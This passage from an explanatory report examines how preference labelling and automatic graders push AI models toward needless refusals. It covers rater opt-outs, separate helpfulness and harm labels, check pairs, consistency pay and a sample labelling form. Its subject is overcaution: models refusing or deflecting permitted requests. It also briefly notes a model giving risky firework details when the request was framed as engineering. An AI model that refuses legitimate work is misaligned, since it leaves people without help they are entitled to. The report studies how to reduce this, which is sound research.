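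| Labels lost to the opt-out | Labels left | Answer wins | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because raters must choose | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
| The 400 pairs that raters can't judge | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Those 400, and 150 in which the rater would have chosen the answer | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| Those 400, and 150 spread evenly over the rest | 450 | 315 | 70% |
| Those 400, and 150 in which the rater would have chosen the refusal | 450 | 420 | 93% |

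If only the raters who can't judge opt out, the answer's share returns to 70%. If others opt out to save effort, the share stays at 70% as long as they would have chosen the answer as often as everyone else, though the developer gets fewer labels. The share falls to 60% if all of them would have read the long answer and preferred it.

A no-preference option could also raise the answer's share of the votes. A rater in a hurry who must choose may approve the refusal without reading the answer. If "no preference" is quicker to choose, the same rater may pick that instead, which removes a careless vote for the refusal. Raters who opt out to save effort could therefore push the answer's share up or down, and nobody seems to have measured which happens more often in preference labelling.

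These differences would matter a great deal in training. Suppose a model refuses half of these prompts before training. Under the formula for the best possible model, with a penalty weight β of 0.1, it would refuse 31% of them after training on the forced choices, 1.7% if the answer's share were 60%, and about 0.02% if it were 70%. Real training would not follow the formula so closely, but forced choice would clearly push the model much less towards answering.

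Raters can misuse the no-preference option a fair amount before it does worse than forced choice. In this example, the answer's share falls back to 52% only when 225 of the 420 raters who would have chosen the answer opt out. If more than 240 opt out, most of the remaining comparisons favour the refusal.

### When an opt-out helps

The example depends on raters defaulting to the refusal when they can't judge. If they guessed evenly, the answer would get 62% of the forced choices, and an opt-out would have less to correct. An opt-out is therefore most useful on technical prompts judged by people without the relevant training, and least useful on everyday prompts that anyone can judge.

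Pay and audits affect how many raters opt out of pairs they could judge. In the earlier example of a rater who minimises work and blame, approving a refusal unread had an expected cost of 1.6 cents. Opting out would cost nothing if it earned the same pay and was never reviewed, so that rater would do it on every pair. If opting out were unpaid, the rater would lose money by doing it and would probably go back to approving the refusal. A developer could pay for opt-outs and have reviewers check a sample of them to see whether a rater with the same background could reasonably have judged the pair.

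A developer could let raters opt out, ask those who do which response they would pick if they had to, and store that choice separately. Gilljam and Granberg learned that reluctant answers about nuclear power had some value by comparing them with votes. A developer could compare raters' reluctant choices with specialists' judgements of the same pairs. If the two agree no more often than chance, or if the reluctant choices fall mostly on refusals that specialists reject, the developer should leave those choices out of training.

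Someone also has to judge the pairs that raters skip. In the example, the 70% share favouring the answer is right for all 1,000 pairs only if the 400 skipped pairs resemble the rest. Suppose specialists would favour the answer in just 40% of those 400, because many of the answers contain dangerous mistakes. The right overall share would then be 58%, which is closer to the 52% from forced choices than to the 70% from raters who could opt out.

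This is why developers need to record opt-outs by type of prompt. The next table divides the same 1,000 pairs into everyday requests and questions about medicines.

| | Everyday requests | Questions about medicines | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Opt-outs | 50 (10%) | 350 (70%) | 400 (40%) |
| Labels left | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Answer wins | 360 (80%) | 60 (40%) | 420 (70%) |

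Raters prefer refusals when the question is about medicines, but a developer who sees only the last column would conclude that they prefer answers. Questions about medicines make up half the prompts but only a quarter of the labels. Giving both subjects equal weight would lower the answer's share to 60%, but that figure would depend heavily on 150 labels from the few raters who felt able to judge, some of whom may have been overconfident.

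Without the breakdown, the developer might also train a reward model on few medical comparisons, leaving it to extrapolate from everyday ones. The gap in OpenAI's safety data led to refusals, but this one could push the model towards answering medical questions it should handle more carefully. If the developer could see that raters had opted out of 70% of the pairs on one subject, it would know to hire pharmacists for those 350 pairs before training on the rest.

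## Ways to collect labels that resist the lean

An "unsure" button helps only with pairs a rater can't judge. For other pairs, a developer can change the question, how much work each choice takes, or the mistakes reviewers look for. Researchers have trained models using separate questions about helpfulness and harm, and using automatic graders instead of human raters. Most other designs are proposals based on indirect evidence.

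### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

Raters asked to pick the less harmful response will tend to pick refusals, so the simplest remedy is to ask which response is better overall. This requires nothing extra and lets raters choose a useful answer over a needless refusal. But each rater then has to weigh usefulness against danger, and careful raters may weigh them differently.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared this single question with separate ones in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, detailed instructions can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so the rater doesn't have to decide which matters more.

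Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. Raters can also agree because they share a lean, so agreement alone is weak evidence of good labels, but the spot checks suggest that the single question was harder to answer well.

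The developer still has to combine the two sets of labels. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call cost. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. One way to combine them is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score. The table shows this calculation for three invented responses to one borderline prompt.

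| Response | Helpfulness | Cost | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | −4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Careful answer | 1.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Dangerous answer | 2.0 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | −1.0 |

The dangerous answer wins at a weight of 0.1 and the refusal wins at 1. The careful answer wins only at weights between about 0.13 and 0.43, and the right range would differ for other prompts. Safe RLHF instead uses a limit:

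maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

If the limit is zero and applies to each response, the careful answer ranks above the refusal. Both responses are already under the limit, so the refusal gets no extra credit for being even safer.

In practice the limit applies to the average over many responses. Training enforces it with a weight that rises while the average is above the limit and falls once it is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the model more helpful than before.

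Even if every label were correct, the choice of limit could still lead a model to refuse too much. Dai and colleagues set the limit to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. In the example, the refusal's cost of −4 would help a model meet the stricter limit, while the careful answer's −1 would not.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected single and separate labels on a larger scale. They trained three small models on each kind of label and measured how often each trained model beat its original version.

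| Starting model | More helpful, single labels | More helpful, separate labels | More harmless, single labels | More harmless, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, though once by only 0.4 points. The training method changed along with the labels, so part of the gain may come from the cost limit. These win rates also don't show how often the models refused harmless requests.

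Separate questions take raters longer, and the guidelines can still favour non-answers. Ji and colleagues' guidelines include an example about how to capture a Florida panther. One response describes tranquillisers, and the other warns of the legal consequences and suggests supporting conservation. Ji and colleagues call the warning correct, in a passage about checking facts, not safety. Protecting an endangered animal is a good reason to withhold the method, but a rater could conclude from the example that redirecting the user is more helpful than answering.

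### Putting refusals among the losing responses

No question put to raters can correct a lean towards refusals if the data contain no refusals that should be rejected, as OpenAI found in 2024. Developers can add such refusals for safe prompts, as OpenAI and the Nemotron developers have both done in training. This is cheap because once experts agree that a prompt is harmless, the developer can label the refusal as the rejected response without asking a rater.

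The supplied responses should include deflections and vague replies as well as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Otherwise the model may learn to avoid the apology but still not answer. If someone wrongly classes a dangerous prompt as safe, this method trains the model to answer it, so borderline prompts still need a rater's judgement.

### Making both choices take similar work

Five designs address the difference in effort between approving a quick refusal and checking a long answer. Some projects already use versions of the last three, but there is only indirect evidence that any of the five would reduce needless refusals.

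| Design | How it should help | Main cost | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make raters name the harm before choosing a refusal | A hasty refusal no longer saves work | Extra writing | Raters approve dangerous answers to avoid writing |
| Match the lengths of the responses | Both take about as long to read | Someone has to edit them | Raters judge text that the model wouldn't have written |
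| Highlight claims to check | Raters know where to look in a long answer | Software or staff must choose the claims | Raters ignore everything else |
| Send prompts to raters who know the subject | Checking takes them less work | Higher pay and slower delivery | Specialists may worry about remote dangers that the policy accepts |
| Pay by the hour, with no quota | Reading doesn't reduce earnings | More paid time per label | Some raters slow down without reading more |

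If raters had to explain their choice only when they preferred a refusal, they would probably choose fewer justified refusals as well as fewer needless ones, just as extra work led people to accept wrong emissions figures. A fairer form would ask for a one-sentence explanation whichever response the rater chooses.

That sentence would have to be compulsory. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the safety of about 50 AI-generated images each, with an optional comment box. People commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated, and a third never commented.

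In the comments, some people gave distortion or poor image quality as part of what made an image harmful. They also tended to think that images would harm other people more than themselves. The wording of the box therefore matters, because a question such as "Could this harm anyone?" may produce more caution than "Which words break the policy?"

Padding the refusal to match the answer's length could make the lean worse, since longer ethical refusals won more often on Arena. Shortening the answer is safer, as long as it keeps the information that makes it useful.

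Ji and colleagues tried something close to highlighting. Their form showed GPT-4's safety verdict and reasons beside each response. They say this saved reading time and made the labels more consistent. But a rater who sees the word "unsafe" can reject an answer without reading it, then point to GPT-4's verdict if a reviewer objects. Highlighting a claim without giving a verdict avoids this. The form should also highlight the claim in a refusal that the model shouldn't help.

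The same project let raters withdraw pairs that needed specialist knowledge of subjects such as coding, finance or physics. Its 28 raters worked full time for an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage. Quality checks still became the project's main bottleneck. The project had no comparison group working under other terms, so it can't show whether hourly pay changed how often raters chose refusals.

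### Checking for needless refusals

A rating firm could remove the advantage of approving every refusal by mixing two kinds of test pair, both with known correct labels, into the ordinary work. The refusal should win when the alternative is a dangerous answer and lose when the request is harmless. The firm would count the two kinds of mistake separately and penalise them equally.

Planting questions with known answers is common in data labelling, but balancing them in this way is a proposal. A firm wouldn't need many. Suppose a careful rater wrongly chooses the refusal in 10% of the harmless pairs, and a rater who often chooses refusals automatically makes the same mistake in 37%. If the firm gives each rater 20 such pairs and flags anyone who makes five or more mistakes, it will catch about 91% of the raters who lean towards refusals and wrongly flag about 4% of the careful ones. Adding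 20 pairs of the other kind would bring the checks to 4% of a 1,000-pair workload.

Check pairs should be clear-cut, because careful people can disagree about borderline ones. The firm also needs to disguise them and replace them often, or raters will take care only when they recognise one. The answer key can also have a lean. Dai and colleagues kept about 70 of 200 candidates, all of whom had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. A test like that selects people who share the researchers' views on refusals, even if those views are wrong.

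### Paying raters to be consistent

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how a firm could pay for careful work when honest raters disagree. In their model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The firm can't see η and has to estimate it from a sample of the rater's labels.

Checking raters against an expert works badly on close pairs. Suppose 70% of careful people would choose response A, and the expert has the same 70% chance of choosing it. A careful rater will then match the expert only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while someone flipping a coin will match 50%. For three of the four public datasets Liu and colleagues examined, a firm would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones.

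They propose giving the rater some pairs twice instead. The chance that the rater makes the same choice both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that a rater who has read a pair carefully still ends up guessing. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful will repeat 95% of their choices. One who is careful half the time will repeat 72.5%, and one who always flips a coin will repeat 50%.

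The firm can then pay a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, or pay a little more for each repeated choice. Both schemes leave the firm worse off than if it could observe η directly, because raters dislike pay that depends partly on luck and need compensation for it. With n repeated pairs, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and 1/n under gradual pay. Going from 100 to 400 repeated pairs would therefore cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under the bonus and 25% under gradual pay.

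Liu and colleagues support these results with proofs and simulations, which depend on several assumptions:

- Raters choose how careful to be by weighing pay against effort, and each further increase in care costs them at least as much effort as the last.
- The firm knows enough about raters' preferences to predict how they will respond to a pay scheme.
- A rater is equally likely to be careless on every pair, however long the responses are.
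- Careless raters choose at random.

The firm also needs to know δ. Otherwise it can't tell whether raters who often change their choices are careless and need a reason to work harder, or are already trying their best to choose between nearly equal responses.

The assumption that careless raters choose at random matters most for refusals, because a rater who always chooses the refusal will repeat every choice and earn the full payment. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative" look reliable even though they are answering a different question. The next table shows how four kinds of rater would do on repeated pairs and on both kinds of check pair.

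| Rater | Repeats own choice | Correct when the answer is dangerous | Correct when the refusal is needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with 10% random mistakes | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses the refusal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always chooses the answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A bonus based only on whether raters repeat their earlier choices rewards the two raters who never need to read. Basing it on the average of the last two columns gives the careful rater 90% of the bonus and everyone else 50%. Repeated pairs are still useful for diagnosis. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions to find raters with no stable opinion, and rewording them to find opinions that depend on the phrasing.

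### Replacing raters with automatic graders

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI used automatic graders in the safety training of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to phrasing. For example, the model o3 gave the full electrical details of igniting a firework compound when the request was framed as an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same details sounded slightly more suspicious.

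The newer method judges the response instead of the user. One grader scores its safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A refusal can get some credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and offers alternatives. The scores below are invented, for a request that would be risky to answer in full detail.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
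|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General overview without the risky details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full details | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing so that overviews could count as safe. The test is now whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a response may broadly describe the best-known car theft methods but may not give step-by-step guidance.

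Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer than the one trained to refuse on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. It was also more helpful when only safe responses were counted. Another language model graded this test, though OpenAI also used human reviewers.

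This method can still favour refusals if the safety grader is too strict. Suppose a harmless question contains alarming words. A full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, while a refusal with alternatives scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The answer wins only if its safety score is above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the alarming words lead the grader to score the answer's safety at 0.4, the refusal wins by 0.40 to 0.36. A helpfulness grader that scores polite refusals too highly has the same effect. If it gives the refusal 0.6, the answer needs a safety score above 0.67.

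A general overview can also be evasive if it doesn't say what it leaves out. GPT-5 avoided this in its reply to the firework question by declining to give the figures, explaining why, and offering to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, which makes it more important for graders to check whether an answer states what it omits.

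Kim and Kumar use two competing rewards to train a model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, one reward is for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning, up to a cap, and the other is for giving a safe final answer. They want the model to work out what the user might want before deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI's moderation tool supplies both scores. When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the rewards to the whole response, the reasoning grew increasingly harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. Rewarding each part separately avoided this.

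They then tested how well the model resisted attacks and how often it answered harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Its combined score was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for safe answers and 0.910 for one trained on the sum of the rewards. An earlier model with more than four times as many parameters scored 0.909.

The combined score is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²)/2), so a model that does badly on one measure can still score fairly high. A model that refused everything would have perfect safety and no compliance, and would score 0.71. It would score zero under the harmonic mean that Mu and colleagues used. The gain from 0.892 to 0.930 therefore doesn't show by itself how much over-refusal fell.

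Competing rewards also require someone to sort the training prompts into harmful and harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, a bare refusal can earn full marks for safety. If a harmless but borderline prompt is sorted as harmful, the model learns to refuse it even if no rater preferred the refusal.

Graders that compare whole responses can lean too. In a second 2025 study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch compared Arena visitors' votes with the judgements of two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models rated ethical refusals more favourably than the visitors did, but showed no such difference on technical refusals. Replacing visitors' votes with these models' judgements would therefore push training towards refusing, though the models weren't necessarily wrong, since visitors may be too hard on justified refusals. The automatic judge in *Diverging Preferences* favoured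 compliance, so developers can't assume that every grader leans towards refusal.

Automatic grading moves the lean into the policy, the sorting of prompts and the grader. It is easier to find there because a developer can read the policy and cheaply run the grader on 1,000 check pairs after every change. But people still have to decide which response should win in each check pair.

### A completed labelling form

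The form below combines several of these designs for a borderline request. The entries show how a careful rater might fill it in.

| Part of the form | What it contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "I've locked my keys in my car and the spare is two hours away. How can I get in?" | |
| Policy | Help people get into their own cars. Decline if the user says or implies that the car is someone else's. | |
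| Response A | "I can't help with opening a locked vehicle. Please contact a locksmith." | |
| Response B | "Try every door and the boot first. Your breakdown cover may include lockouts. If not, a locksmith or a long-reach kit can usually open the door. Don't push tools down inside the door, where they can damage wiring." | |
| 1. Permission | Does the policy allow this request? *Yes / Only in part / No / Can't tell* | Yes |
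| 2. Helpfulness | How far does each response give the user what they asked for? *0 (not at all) to 3 (fully)* | A: 1; B: 3 |
| 3. Claims to check | A: "I can't help." Does the policy require this? B: "they can damage wiring." Is this true? *Yes / No / Can't check* | A: No; B: Yes |
| 4. Harm | Does either response contain anything the policy forbids? *No / Yes (quote the words) / Can't tell* | A: No; B: No |
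| 5. Best response | Which is the best response under the policy? *A much better / A slightly better / Equally good / B slightly better / B much better / Both bad / Unsure after reading both / I can't check the claims* | B much better |
| 6. Reason | Explain your choice in one sentence, whichever response you chose. | "It's the user's own car, and A refuses something the policy allows." |
| Hidden from the rater | Refusal shown first (random). Harm question before best-response question (random). Check pair: the refusal is needless. Repeat in two weeks with the responses swapped. | Check passed |

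Half of the raters would see question 5 before question 4, to reveal any effect of the order. Raters would have no time limit and would earn an hourly wage. At $15 an hour, a form that takes four minutes costs $1.

The developer combines the answers using a rule that rejects any response containing forbidden material and then prefers the more helpful of those that remain. The rule picks B, as the rater did in question 5. If the rule and the rater had disagreed, a second rater would have judged the pair.

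In a matching check pair, the request is the same except that the car belongs to a neighbour who doesn't know about it. The rater should then answer "No" to question 1, quote the advice about the long-reach kit in question 4, and choose the refusal.
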